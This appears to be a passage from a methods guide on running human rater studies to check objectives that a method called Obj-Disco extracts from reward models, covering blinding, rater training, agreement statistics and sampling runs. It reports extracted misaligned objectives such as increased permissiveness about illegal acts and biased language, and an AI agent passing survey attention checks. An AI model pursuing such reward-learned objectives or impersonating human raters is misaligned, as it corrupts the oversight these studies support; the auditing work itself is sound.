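In the third study, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), raters scored interpretability from 0 to 100. The paper calls them crowdworkers, but they were machine learning researchers recruited from a Slack channel for people interested in AI safety. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this influenced the results, and expect that a random sample of people would have varied more.

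The average scores were 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons, 52.8 for randomly chosen features, and 81.5 for the features that mattered most to a classifier of people's occupations. Differences this large are informative even on a loosely defined scale. But we can't tell from an average of 52.8 whether most raters found most features moderately clear, or whether they found half of them obvious and the other half meaningless. Raters may also use the scale differently, with one giving 60 to a feature that another would give 80.

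The most useful finding for anyone writing instructions is that many raters tended to describe features by subject, such as "text about politics", and overlook grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. Two raters who both wrote "politics" for a feature that responds to plural nouns would agree perfectly but both be wrong. Marks and colleagues suggest testing different versions of the instructions. Raters of response trajectories could make a similar mistake by noticing that the answers are about crime but missing a change in their layout, so the instructions could have them check content, tone and format in turn.

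| Study | Raters | Answer | What the results leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Experts, working separately | Yes, Maybe or No | Whether two raters would agree about one feature |
| Kissane and colleagues | Two authors, working together | Interpretable or not | Whether either author would have given the same answers alone |
| Marks and colleagues | Machine learning researchers | 0 to 100 | Whether the same score means the same thing to different raters |

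None of the three studies gave the same features to different kinds of rater or tried more than one scale, so comparing their results can't show which design produces the best agreement.

### Hide what could sway the raters

Raters may score a response higher if they know it comes from a favoured method or from the end of training. The researcher should hide the method, the checkpoint, the reward and the automated judge's score, and shuffle the order of responses separately for each rater.

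Mistakes can reveal some of this to raters. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' study, a debugging problem led raters to judge the features from one part of the second language model in a separate batch, so they knew which part those features came from. They still didn't know which type of autoencoder had produced each feature, so the main comparison was probably unaffected. The paper reports the lapse, so readers can judge its effect for themselves.

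Removing labels may not be enough to hide the checkpoint from raters of extracted objectives, because the text can reveal it. In one of Obj-Disco's trajectories, about Swedish metal music, the first three answers are plain paragraphs and the last two are numbered lists. After a few such examples, a rater may guess that lists come from later checkpoints. If the objective starts with "increase", the rater may then give the list a higher score without reading it closely.

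The researcher could remove the formatting, unless the objective is about organisation or clarity. The researcher could also ask raters at the end of the study to guess which response came later in each of several pairs. If they do much better than chance, the blinding failed, and the researcher should check whether their scores followed their guesses. To prevent the problem, the researcher can add pairs in which the earlier response has the property and the later one lacks it.

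### Practice without coaching

The best-known evidence on training raters comes from a different task, deciding whether a human or the language model GPT-3 wrote a text. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021) found that untrained evaluators could not tell the difference in any of three domains and relied on surface qualities of the text. It also tested three kinds of training. Training with examples led evaluators to base more judgements on content and raised their recall (the share of target texts they caught), but it did not significantly improve accuracy across all the domains.

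Training can raise evaluators' recall without improving their accuracy if it only makes them label more texts as machine-written. Suppose evaluators read 50 texts by people and 50 by a model. Before training, they label 20 of each group as machine-written, and after training, they label 30 of each. They catch 60% of the machine-written texts instead of 40%, but they still label only 50 of the 100 texts correctly.

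The same could happen with an objective such as "increase response detail". Examples might teach every rater to look for detail and give higher scores, which could make their scores more similar without making anyone better at recognising detail. After practice, the researcher should therefore measure the raters' agreement and also test them on new pairs with a known answer, such as the padded and condensed responses described earlier.

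If feedback during practice treats the automated judge's scores as correct, raters will learn to imitate the judge, and their later agreement with it will be poor evidence that people understand the phrase. Feedback should instead be based on pairs that the researcher has constructed to have a known answer. If the researcher wants to learn how people interpret the phrase without help, raters should practice only with the interface and get no feedback on the phrase's meaning.

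Practice should also include difficult cases. The language model that writes the poor, average and excellent examples for an Obj-Disco objective is prompted to make the differences between them "clear and obvious". Such examples show raters the general direction of the scale but don't help them decide whether a long answer with one useful fact deserves a 4 or a 6, and raters are likely to differ on responses like that.

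To find out whether practice helped, the researcher can randomly assign half of the raters to do it and compare the two groups on the same new items.

### Turn a vague phrase into an instruction

"Improve clarity" is harder to score than it sounds. Chen and colleagues used clarity as a known objective in their controlled experiments, and defined it as clear sentence structure and logical flow for summaries, but as being easy to understand and well organised for dialogue responses. In a longer run on the dialogue task, Obj-Disco returned "Improve clarity and precision in explanations", which adds precision, a property that the original definition didn't mention.

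Precision and ease of understanding can conflict. Consider two explanations of why bread rises:

- "Yeast feeds on sugar and gives off gas, which gets trapped in the dough."
- "*Saccharomyces cerevisiae* ferments simple sugars, and the gluten network retains the carbon dioxide."

The first is easier for most people and the second is more precise. If raters split over which is clearer, the phrase caused the disagreement, and recruiting more raters won't resolve it.

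A scorable instruction needs a direction, a comparison and at least one boundary case. For clarity, it might read:

> Read answers A and B to the same question. Which would be easier for an adult with no background in the subject to follow on a first reading? Consider the order of the points, the sentences and whether the answer explains unfamiliar terms. Ignore length, politeness and whether the facts are correct. An answer that is shorter because it leaves out a necessary step is not clearer. If you see no difference in how easy they are to follow, choose "no clear difference".

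The direction is "easier to follow", and the comparison is with another answer to the same question. The boundary case is a short answer that skips a step. Without guidance, some raters would reward it for being brief and others would mark it down for being incomplete. The best boundary cases come from a pilot in which a few raters explain their judgments and the researcher looks for the responses they disagreed on.

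The rewritten instruction is in effect a new objective. If raters use it while the automated judge still uses "improve clarity", the comparison mixes two definitions. The researcher should give the judge the new wording, score the responses again and check that the scores still predict the reward. The researcher can also write one version about ease of understanding and another about precision, then see which fits the reward better, which can give a more exact description of the reward model than the original vague phrase.

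Rubrics need the same care. The rubric shown to workers for "Increase specificity of qualifications and details" puts several criteria in each band. The lowest band includes vague qualifications, a lack of examples, broad statements and missing distinctions. The rubric doesn't cover a response that draws careful distinctions but offers no examples, so two raters could follow it conscientiously and score that response differently. The next band also includes whether the response addresses the prompt, which is closer to relevance than to specificity. A better rubric would identify the most important criterion and include instructions for scoring responses when the other criteria conflict with it.

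### Scores or comparisons

Comparing two responses suits most extracted objectives because they describe a direction, such as being more permissive. It also removes the effect of differences in raters' strictness, since a harsh rater and a generous one can still pick the same response. The drawbacks are that raters must read two responses for each judgement, and that their choice doesn't show whether either response meets the objective well. A developer worried about permissiveness wants to know how permissive the final policy is, as well as whether it is more permissive than before.

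Raters can provide both scores and comparisons by scoring two responses side by side. Their scores will then depend partly on the pairing, because an average response looks better next to a poor one. Each response should therefore appear in several different pairs.

**Number of points.** Obj-Disco's ten-point rubrics describe only five bands of two scores each, so raters have no guidance on whether to choose 5 or 6, for example. Two raters who always agreed on the band but picked one of its two scores at random would still differ by half a point on average. That is about 0.05 on the paper's scale, or a third of the permitted gap. A five-point scale with one description per point would remove this source of noise.

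A scale with fewer points doesn't always improve agreement. Suppose one rater thinks a response deserves 62 out of 100 and another thinks 68. On a scale of five equal bands, both choose the fourth. If their impressions were 58 and 62, which are closer together, they would choose different bands. Two raters who guess evenly among the options will match 50% of the time on a two-point scale, 20% on five points and 10% on ten. The percentage of identical answers is therefore not comparable between studies with different scales, and the researcher needs a chance-corrected measure.

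For most extracted objectives, a five-point scale with a description of each point is a sensible starting choice. A scale from 0 to 100 allows finer distinctions, but only if raters can make them consistently. The researcher can check this by showing each rater a few responses twice, with other responses in between. If a rater's two scores for the same response usually differ by 15 points, a one-point difference between two responses is not meaningful.

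**A "cannot tell" option.** "Maybe" in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' study could mean that the feature was partly interpretable or that the rater wasn't sure. The analysis scored it halfway between "No" and "Yes", which fits the first meaning better than the second. Separate answers, such as "no clear difference" and "I don't know enough to judge", work better. Frequent use of the first suggests that the responses are too similar, and frequent use of the second suggests that the researcher chose the wrong raters.

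These options usually raise agreement on the remaining answers, because raters tend to skip the hardest items. In an invented example, two raters agree on 90% of 80 clear pairs and on half of 20 unclear ones, giving 82% overall. If both skip the unclear pairs, their agreement rises to 90%, although they understand the objective no better. The researcher should report both the agreement and how often raters skipped.

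In the test where raters predict the reward, they need to answer for every pair, for the reasons given earlier. The researcher can require a choice and then ask raters whether they guessed.

### How much raters have to read

Obj-Disco's studies differed greatly in workload. Workers in the identification study answered 20 questions on average, which meant reading about 400 responses if they read everything. Workers in the matching study answered 30 questions on average, with about 150 responses in total. The scoring study's interface also showed a count of 30 questions, but each had only one response to score, along with the rubric and examples.

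The scoring study left out trajectories to spare workers effort, which was reasonable because showing five responses for each of the 400 judgements would have multiplied the reading. This also fits Chen and colleagues' definition of interpretability, which compares scores for one response at a time. It avoided a bias too, because workers who saw the checkpoints in order might have given steadily rising scores just because the objective began with "increase".

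But it means that the correlation of 0.497 concerns only the amount of a property in a single response. The correlation can't show whether people would see that property grow during training, which is what the objective implies. The identification study comes closer to testing this, and its workers performed at chance when the trajectories were random.

Comparing only the first and last answers to each prompt, in random order, would be a good compromise. For 400 judgements, raters would read 800 responses, compared with 2,000 for full trajectories. This comparison would miss a property that rises and then falls, but a smaller group of raters could check for that using full trajectories.

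The researcher can measure fatigue by showing each rater the questions in a different order and comparing agreement on the first ten with agreement on the last ten. A clear drop means that sessions are too long. Pay should reflect reading time, because a worker who is paid a fixed amount per question earns less per hour by reading carefully. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* aimed for about $10 an hour and raised pay in proportion to the difficulty that training added.

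### Crowd workers who answer with AI

Long texts and low pay give workers a reason to paste the task into a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*). Chatbots save the most effort on writing tasks like this one, so the share may differ for workers who only click on a score. The figure is also too old to estimate current use.

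The usual defence was the attention check, a question that anyone who reads the instructions can answer. In 2025, Westwood reported in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* that an AI agent he built to complete online surveys passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. The result doesn't show how many respondents use such an agent, but researchers can no longer treat a passed check as evidence that a person answered. Attention checks are still useful for catching people who click at random.

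AI-generated answers are especially harmful in a study of extracted objectives, because they can make the automated judge look better than it is. If some of the supposedly human scores in a scoring test come from language models, the test partly compares the judge, which is also a language model, with similar models.

To estimate roughly how large the effect could be, suppose a third of the answers come from a chatbot whose scores correlate with the judge's at 0.9, and the rest come from people whose scores correlate with the judge's at 0.3. If both groups have the same averages and spread, the overall correlation is $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.9) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.3) = 0.5$, which is almost exactly the correlation in Obj-Disco's scoring study. These numbers are only illustrative. There is no evidence that the study's workers used AI, but the published correlation can't rule it out.

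The most dependable safeguard is to know who the raters are and watch them work. A few developers or students can score 50 responses each in a supervised session, in person or on a video call with a shared screen. This costs more per judgement than crowdwork, but a small set of scores known to come from humans is more useful than a large set of uncertain origin.

When a study needs more raters than that, the researcher can:

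- tell workers plainly not to use AI and explain that the study needs their own reading, even if they are unsure;
- keep sessions short and pay for the time that careful reading takes;
- call back a random sample of workers and ask them to explain some of their choices aloud;
- give the same items to a supervised group and compare the results.

Asking raters to explain their ratings in writing is a weaker safeguard than it once was, because a chatbot can easily write the explanations. Blocking copying may discourage casual chatbot use, but raters can still photograph the screen or run an agent that operates the browser.

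The researcher should set the exclusion rules before seeing the scores, and base them on evidence such as impossibly short reading times or a worker's inability to explain their answers. Removing workers just because their scores look too much like a language model's would also remove honest raters who happen to agree with the judge, which would bias the study toward disagreement with the judge. If the crowd still agrees with the judge much more closely than the supervised group does, the researcher should trust the supervised scores.

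## Measure how far the raters agree

Agreement among raters who followed the same instructions shows whether they read the objective in the same way. It also limits how closely any automated judge can match them, so a human–judge correlation such as Obj-Disco's 0.497 means little unless the raters' agreement is also known.

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of responses to which two raters give the same answer. It can be high even when the ratings are independent, meaning that one rater's answer gives no information about the other's. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes two such observers who agree on 68% of subjects. Two raters could reach the same figure by each saying "yes" at random to 80% of responses, because they would both say yes to 64% and both say no to 4%.

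### Cohen's kappa and the base-rate problem

As *Beyond kappa* (1999) recounts, Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to discount this kind of agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. To find $P_e$ for yes-or-no answers, the researcher multiplies the two raters' shares of "yes", multiplies their shares of "no", and adds the two products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 if the raters agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

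Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 responses is detailed, and agree on 92. Kappa depends heavily on how those 92 divide between yes and no.

| Sample | Both yes | Both no | Only A says yes | Only B says yes | $P_e$ | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 90 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.887 | 0.29 |
| Balanced | 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.84 |

In the lopsided sample, each rater says yes to 94 responses, so $P_e$ is $0.94^2 + 0.06^2 = 0.887$. Kappa is then $(0.92 - 0.887)/(1 - 0.887)$, or about 0.29. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox of high agreement and low kappa in 1990.

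The same two raters, with the same accuracy, could have produced both rows from different samples. Suppose each rater mislabels 4.2% of responses, independently of the other. The expected counts then round to those in the lopsided row if 98 of the 100 responses really are detailed, and to those in the balanced row if 50 are.

The low kappa does reflect a real problem. In the lopsided sample, about four of each rater's six "no" answers are mistakes, so a researcher who used one rater's answers to find the responses that lack detail would be wrong more often than right.

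The problem begins well before 94%. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa for raters of different accuracy, and the effect becomes evident once more than 60% of cases are positive. Studies of extracted objectives will often pass 60%, because most responses may have the property that training rewarded by the last checkpoint.

Feinstein and Cicchetti also noticed that kappa can be higher when raters differ more in strictness. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives several examples in which two raters agree on 60 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.13 when the raters say yes 60 and 70 times, but 0.26 when they say yes 60 and 30 times, because raters who differ this much would agree less often by chance. A researcher should therefore report how often each rater said yes, since raters can differ greatly in strictness and still have a respectable kappa.

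### Alternatives to kappa

Statisticians have proposed several replacements for kappa. The simplest is the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which is $2P_o - 1$. It treats chance agreement as 50% however often the raters use each label, so it is percentage agreement on a different scale. *Navigating the Spectrum*, a comparison of AI and radiologists' readings of chest X-rays, argues that PABAK loses information by removing the effects of prevalence and of differences between raters.

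Gwet's AC1 uses kappa's formula but calculates chance agreement as $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of "yes" answers, so chance agreement falls as the answers become lopsided. In Cohen's kappa, it rises.

Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's B-statistic. It squares the number of agreements in each category, adds the squares, and divides by the sum of the products of the two raters' totals for each category. For the lopsided sample, that is $(90^2 + 2^2)/(94^2 + 6^2)$, or 0.91.

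Another approach is to report agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately instead of combining them into a single number. Agreement on "yes" is twice the number of items both raters marked "yes", divided by the total number of "yes" answers they gave. For the lopsided sample, this is 180/188.

The table below shows these measures for both samples. The last column shows the measures for two raters who each say yes at random to 94% of the responses.

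| Measure | Lopsided sample | Balanced sample | Random answers, 94% yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| B-statistic | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on "yes" | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Agreement on "no" | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.06 |

The last column shows a serious problem with PABAK, AC1 and the B-statistic. They avoid the paradox, but they are also high for raters who never read the responses. For such raters, kappa is 0 and agreement on "no" is close to 0.

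This happens in practice. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports several diagnoses of personality disorder for which kappa was 0 and AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. If one rater diagnoses a disorder in one patient out of ten and the other diagnoses it in none, kappa is 0 and AC1 is 0.89. The raters have never agreed that anyone has the disorder, but the AC1 doesn't show this.

It is safest to publish the four counts, kappa, and the separate agreement on "yes" and "no". Readers can use the counts to calculate any other measure they prefer. *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* likewise argues against reporting kappa alone, and *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* considers the separate figures the most informative for clinicians. However, neither of the separate figures allows for chance, so agreement on "yes" can be as high as 0.94 even when the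 answers are random.

A researcher who can choose the responses in advance can avoid much of the difficulty. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* suggests including similar numbers of positive and negative cases. The resulting kappa shows whether raters can tell positive from negative cases, but it will overstate their agreement on a batch of final-checkpoint responses if nearly all of them have the property.

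### Scales and larger groups of raters

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a five-point scale, raters who choose 4 and 5 count as disagreeing just as much as raters who choose 1 and 5. Weighted kappa corrects this by giving each kind of disagreement a cost:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of responses that the first rater scores $i$ and the second scores $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance given how often each rater uses each score, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that disagreement. The common quadratic weights set $w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$, so a one-point disagreement has a weight of 1 and a four-point disagreement has a weight of 16. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found by simulation that the measure needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on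 the length of the scale. The main objection, as *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation* points out, is that the weights are arbitrary. A researcher should report the weights and choose them before seeing the scores.

Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, $1 - D_o/D_e$. $D_o$ is the average disagreement between two scores for the same response, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between two scores picked at random from the whole study. Alpha works with any number of raters and doesn't require every rater to score every response, so it suits crowdwork. The researcher chooses a measure of disagreement that fits the data, such as the squared difference for numerical scores.

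The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{responses}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variation due to some raters being stricter than others. This version of the ICC includes it and so measures absolute agreement, while a version without it measures only consistency. Suppose one rater scores three responses 2, 4 and 6, and another scores them 4, 6 and 8. Their percentage agreement is zero, but they rank the responses identically. The ICC for consistency is 1.00 and the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67. As with the gap between raters and the judge, which version to report depends on whether a constant difference in strictness matters for the intended use.

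The choice of measure then depends on the kind of answer and on who gave it.

| Answers | Two raters who both judge every response | Three or more raters, or missing scores |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, or labels with no order | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha for unordered categories |
| A short ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa | Krippendorff's alpha for ordered categories |
| Numerical scores, such as 0 to 100 | Intraclass correlation | Intraclass correlation if every rater scores every response, otherwise Krippendorff's alpha for numerical data |

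Alpha also has the base-rate problem, because two answers picked at random will usually match if nearly all the answers are "yes". *Measuring agreement among several raters* generalises Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) to items that can belong to more than one category. It advises calculating the coefficient for each category as well as overall, because the overall figure can hide the same problem in a single category.

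### Cut-offs and the 40-feature study

Researchers often describe kappa in words, usually on a scale from Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives their bands as 0.21 to 0.40 for "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 for "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 for "substantial" and anything higher for "almost perfect". Landis and Koch recommended the bands as a guide but acknowledged that they were arbitrary. Agreement between the two equally accurate raters in the example above would be "fair" on one sample and "almost perfect" on the other. The bands also don't carry over to other coefficients, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply them to AC1.

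A study from September 2026 shows how much agreement can vary within one set of ratings. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that interprets sparse-autoencoder features. It describes the text that activates a feature, the words the feature makes the language model more likely to produce, and how the two are connected. One feature might activate on words about cats and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely".

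Two researchers experienced with such features rated 40 of these interpretations without seeing each other's ratings or the automated judge's scores. They rated how plausible each connection was from 1 to 5 and labelled the connection "Equivalent" (the feature promotes the same concept that activates it), "Shift" (it promotes a different but related concept) or "Break" (there is no clear relation).

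| Question | Agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, from 1 to 5 | 92.5% within one point | 0.841 (weighted kappa) |
| Plausibility of at least 4 | 92.5% | 0.826 (kappa) |
| Equivalent, Shift or Break | 70.0% | 0.576 (kappa) |

Liu and colleagues call the agreement on labels "substantial", although 0.576 is only "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale. More importantly, the raters gave different labels to 12 of the 40 features.

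The published figures for the labels, 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.576, imply a $P_e$ of about 0.29. If both raters had used the three labels at the same rates, $P_e$ would have been at least one third, so they must have used them at different rates. This difference raised kappa, as in Shankar and Bangdiwala's example. With equal rates and the same 70% agreement, kappa could have been at most 0.55.

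Raters are likely to disagree about the boundary between "Equivalent" and "Shift". In the definitions Liu and colleagues wrote for their automated classifier, a feature is Equivalent if its output "directly expresses, completes, or amplifies" the concept that activates it. If a feature activates on "rain" and promotes "wet", one careful rater could say that wetness expresses the idea of rain, while another could say that it is a consequence of rain and so a different concept. More practice wouldn't resolve this disagreement unless the definition made clear how to classify such cases.

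Two aspects of the study probably make its agreement on plausibility look better than it would be in ordinary use. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, so comparing 0.841 directly with 0.576 exaggerates the difference between the tasks. Liu and colleagues also chose the 40 features to include low, middle and high scores from the judge, which is sensible for testing the judge but includes more clear failures than a random sample would. If the raters had accepted 90% of a random sample and still agreed on 92.5% of it, their kappa would have been about 0.58, not 0.826.

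The threshold for acceptable agreement should depend on how the researcher will use the ratings. A kappa of 0.5 may be adequate for comparing two extraction methods across hundreds of objectives, because individual errors partly cancel out. It is probably too low if one rater's "no" is enough to discard an objective.

### What unreliable raters do to a correlation

Noisy raters lower a human–judge correlation because noise adds to the spread of the human scores without adding anything that the judge's scores could match. If the errors of raters and judge are unrelated, the effect is

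$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_h R_j}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that noise-free scores would have. $R_h$ and $R_j$ are the reliabilities of a human rater and of the judge, meaning the share of variation in their scores that isn't noise. A single-rater intraclass correlation estimates $R_h$. Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_h R_j}$ gives the corrected correlation.

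The observed correlation in Obj-Disco's scoring study is 0.497. If the judge's reliability is 0.9, the corrected correlation depends on the workers' reliability as follows.

| Reliability of one worker | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 1.17 (impossible) |

With a worker reliability of 0.5, the judge and the workers differ noticeably in how they apply the objectives, and the researcher should look for the reason. With a reliability of 0.3, they apply them in almost the same way and the workers' scores are just noisy, so changing the judge would waste time. The last row also puts a lower limit on the workers' reliability. A true correlation can't exceed 1, so if the judge's reliability was 0.9, the workers' was probably at least about 0.27, allowing for sampling error.

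Chen and colleagues report no inter-rater coefficient for the studies, so readers can't tell these cases apart. If more than one worker scored some of the responses, the stored data might be enough to calculate one.

Liu and colleagues' study is easier to interpret because it reports how well the humans agreed. The automated judge's scores had rank correlations of 0.809 and 0.777 with the two researchers' plausibility ratings, and the researchers' ratings had a correlation of 0.865 with each other. If we take 0.865 as the reliability of one researcher and treat the judge as free of noise, correcting the judge's average correlation of 0.793 gives about $0.793/\sqrt{0.865}$, or 0.85. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but the judge clearly agrees well with these two raters. The agreement is not perfect, since a perfect judge would have reached about 0.93 before correction.

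The correction assumes that the raters' errors are unrelated to the judge's. If both mistake length for detail, their errors are related, and the corrected correlation will be too high. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* examines how misclassification weakens the measured association between yes-or-no variables, and similarly warns that errors in paired measurements may not be independent.

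A language-model judge that scores the same response twice with the same prompt may give almost identical scores, which would suggest a reliability near 1. But Obj-Disco's rubrics and examples come from language-model calls, and a newly generated rubric might produce different scores. To measure how reliably the judge applies the phrase, the researcher should generate several rubrics and compare the resulting scores.

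The corrected correlation should appear next to the observed one, because it estimates how well the judge would match the average of a very large group of raters, and no one has measured that average.

### Averaging several raters

It is better to reduce the noise than to correct for it, and averaging several raters' scores does this. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ raters, where $R$ is the reliability of one:

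$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

If one rater has a reliability of 0.4, the average of five has a reliability of $2/2.6$, or about 0.77. The gains shrink as the group grows. Ten raters reach 0.87, and it takes 14 to reach 0.9.

Averaging would also help separate the two explanations for Obj-Disco's correlation. If single-worker reliability was 0.5 and the true correlation 0.74, averaging five workers' ratings would raise the observed correlation from 0.497 to about 0.64. If reliability was 0.3 and the true correlation 0.96, the same averaging would raise it to about 0.75.

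The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If five raters all give long answers extra credit, their average score will be reliable but biased. Averaging can also hide disagreement about what the phrase means. Suppose half the raters read "detail" as the number of facts and give a padded response a 2, while the other half read it as length and give it an 8. The average is 5, a score that nobody gave. With enough raters from each half, that average becomes very stable, but the phrase is still just as ambiguous. The researcher should therefore examine individual scores before averaging them.

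### Careless raters and ambiguous objectives

Low agreement can mean that some raters were careless or that careful raters understood the objective differently. Comparing the agreement between each pair of raters often distinguishes these cases, but the average agreement doesn't. Suppose four raters score the same responses, with these invented correlations between their scores.

| Pair | One careless rater | Two readings of the objective |
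|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| C and D | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| B and C | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| A and D | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| B and D | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the middle column, D's scores are unrelated to anyone else's, and removing D raises the average to 0.60. In the right-hand column, A and B agree closely, and so do C and D, but the two pairs' scores have little in common. Removing any one rater leaves the average at 0.30. The researcher should ask each pair what they were looking for, because removing raters until the rest agree would select one interpretation and hide the ambiguity.

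Small studies rarely produce patterns this clear, so it helps to collect other evidence. Careless raters tend to score the same response differently when they see it again, miss easy questions with known answers, and do badly on every objective. Raters who interpret an objective differently from one another usually repeat their own scores and get the easy questions right. They disagree on particular responses, such as a long answer with few facts, and may agree well about a different objective.

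Even a careful rater can contradict themselves when an objective is ambiguous. A rater who can't decide whether "detail" means facts or length may use one reading in the morning and the other in the afternoon. Comparing the rater's consistency across objectives helps identify the cause. If they are consistent about politeness but not about detail, the wording is a more likely cause than carelessness.

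Researchers can test a suspected ambiguity directly by rewriting the instruction to remove it and randomly assigning new raters to the old or new wording. If agreement rises only with the new wording, the old wording caused the disagreement. If agreement stays low with both, the raters may be careless, or the rewrite may have missed the source of confusion.

### High agreement about a wrong objective

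Reliability limits how well human scores can predict the reward, but high reliability doesn't guarantee that they predict it at all. If the average human score has a reliability of 0.95, its correlation with the reward could be as high as about 0.97, or it could be zero, as in the earlier case of a reward model that ignores politeness.

Liu and colleagues present their study as evidence that the judge agrees with people about how plausible an interpretation is, not that the interpretations are correct. Two researchers from the same field may well find the same explanations convincing, so a weighted kappa of 0.841 is possible even if some of those explanations are wrong.

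Choosing objectives for their high agreement can make a list less accurate. Raters would probably agree more about "use shorter sentences" than about "improve clarity", because they can count words but have to judge clarity. If the reward model rewards clarity, replacing "improve clarity" with "use shorter sentences" would raise kappa but make the description less accurate. A policy trained on the new phrase might write short sentences that are no easier to follow.

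For the same reason, low agreement is not enough to reject an objective. A reward model may respond to a quality that people recognise only roughly, such as warmth. If single raters are unreliable but the average of ten raters' warmth scores predicts the reward on new responses, the objective describes a real pattern in the reward. Its wording still needs revision before a developer can rely on it, because one person reading it won't know which responses the reward model would favour.

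## Choose the sample and test the result

A human study covers only a few objectives and raters, but a developer wants to know about objectives and raters outside the study. The researcher therefore has to sample runs of the extraction method, objectives from those runs, prompts and raters. A large sample of one doesn't make up for a small sample of another. For example, having 1,000 raters judge the output of a single run would give a very precise result for that run but wouldn't show how much results vary between runs.

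### Sample several runs

Chen and colleagues list the objectives from four Obj-Disco runs in their helpfulness case study. An objective about detail or specificity appears in all four lists, but the lists otherwise have little in common.

| Run | Weight on detail or specificity | Other objectives and their weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | "Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08); "Increase response length and verbosity" (0.27) |
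| 2 | 0.71 | "Increase provision of explicit personal or sensitive details" (0.11) |
| 3 | 0.33 | "Reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities" (0.03); "Amplify biased and prejudiced language usage" (0.10) |
| 4 | 0.78 | "Maximize repetition and verbosity in refusals or disclaimers" (0.03); "Enhance ethical and safety-related content filtering" (0.00) |

Runs 1 and 3 give nearly opposite results on illegal activity. Both could be true, since a policy could discuss illegal acts more freely while endorsing fewer of them. But a developer who saw only run 1 would worry about how the policy handles illegal requests, while seeing only run 3 would reassure them. Raters might understand both phrases perfectly, so a human study of either run would support whichever list the researcher happened to get.

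The lists differ partly because each run draws its prompts at random and the proposer model can give different answers to the same request. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this variation as a limitation of the method.

The number of runs a researcher needs depends on whether they are looking for any misaligned objective or a particular one. At the case study's detection rate of 58.8%, four runs have a 97% chance of including at least one misaligned objective. At 42.3%, the lower end of the published confidence interval, it would take six runs to reach 95%. A particular objective can be much rarer than misaligned objectives in general. If it turned up in one run out of five, the researcher would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

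Three runs per model are also too few to establish a difference between two reward models. Chen and colleagues ran Obj-Disco three times on each of three open-source reward models. They concluded, among other things, that the smaller of two Skywork models produces a policy that hedges on controversial topics, while the larger produces one that refuses unethical requests. Suppose an objective about hedging had appeared in all three runs on the smaller model and in none on the larger. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, would give a two-sided p-value of 0.10, so even the clearest possible result would not be significant. With four runs per model, the p-value would be 0.03. The difference between the Skywork models is a reasonable hypothesis, but it needs more runs to test.

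Even 34 runs per group is not many. When Chen and colleagues picked prompts at random instead of picking badly explained ones, as Obj-Disco does, the share of runs with a misaligned objective fell by 26 percentage points, from 58.8% to 32.4% (p = 0.051).

To count how often an objective recurs, someone has to decide which phrases mean the same thing. Two people could group the phrases separately, without knowing which run each phrase came from, and then compare their groups. The researcher can report the number of runs in which each group appeared and send the common ones to raters. Harmful objectives should go to raters even if they appeared only once, because missing one is worse than wasting a few judgements.

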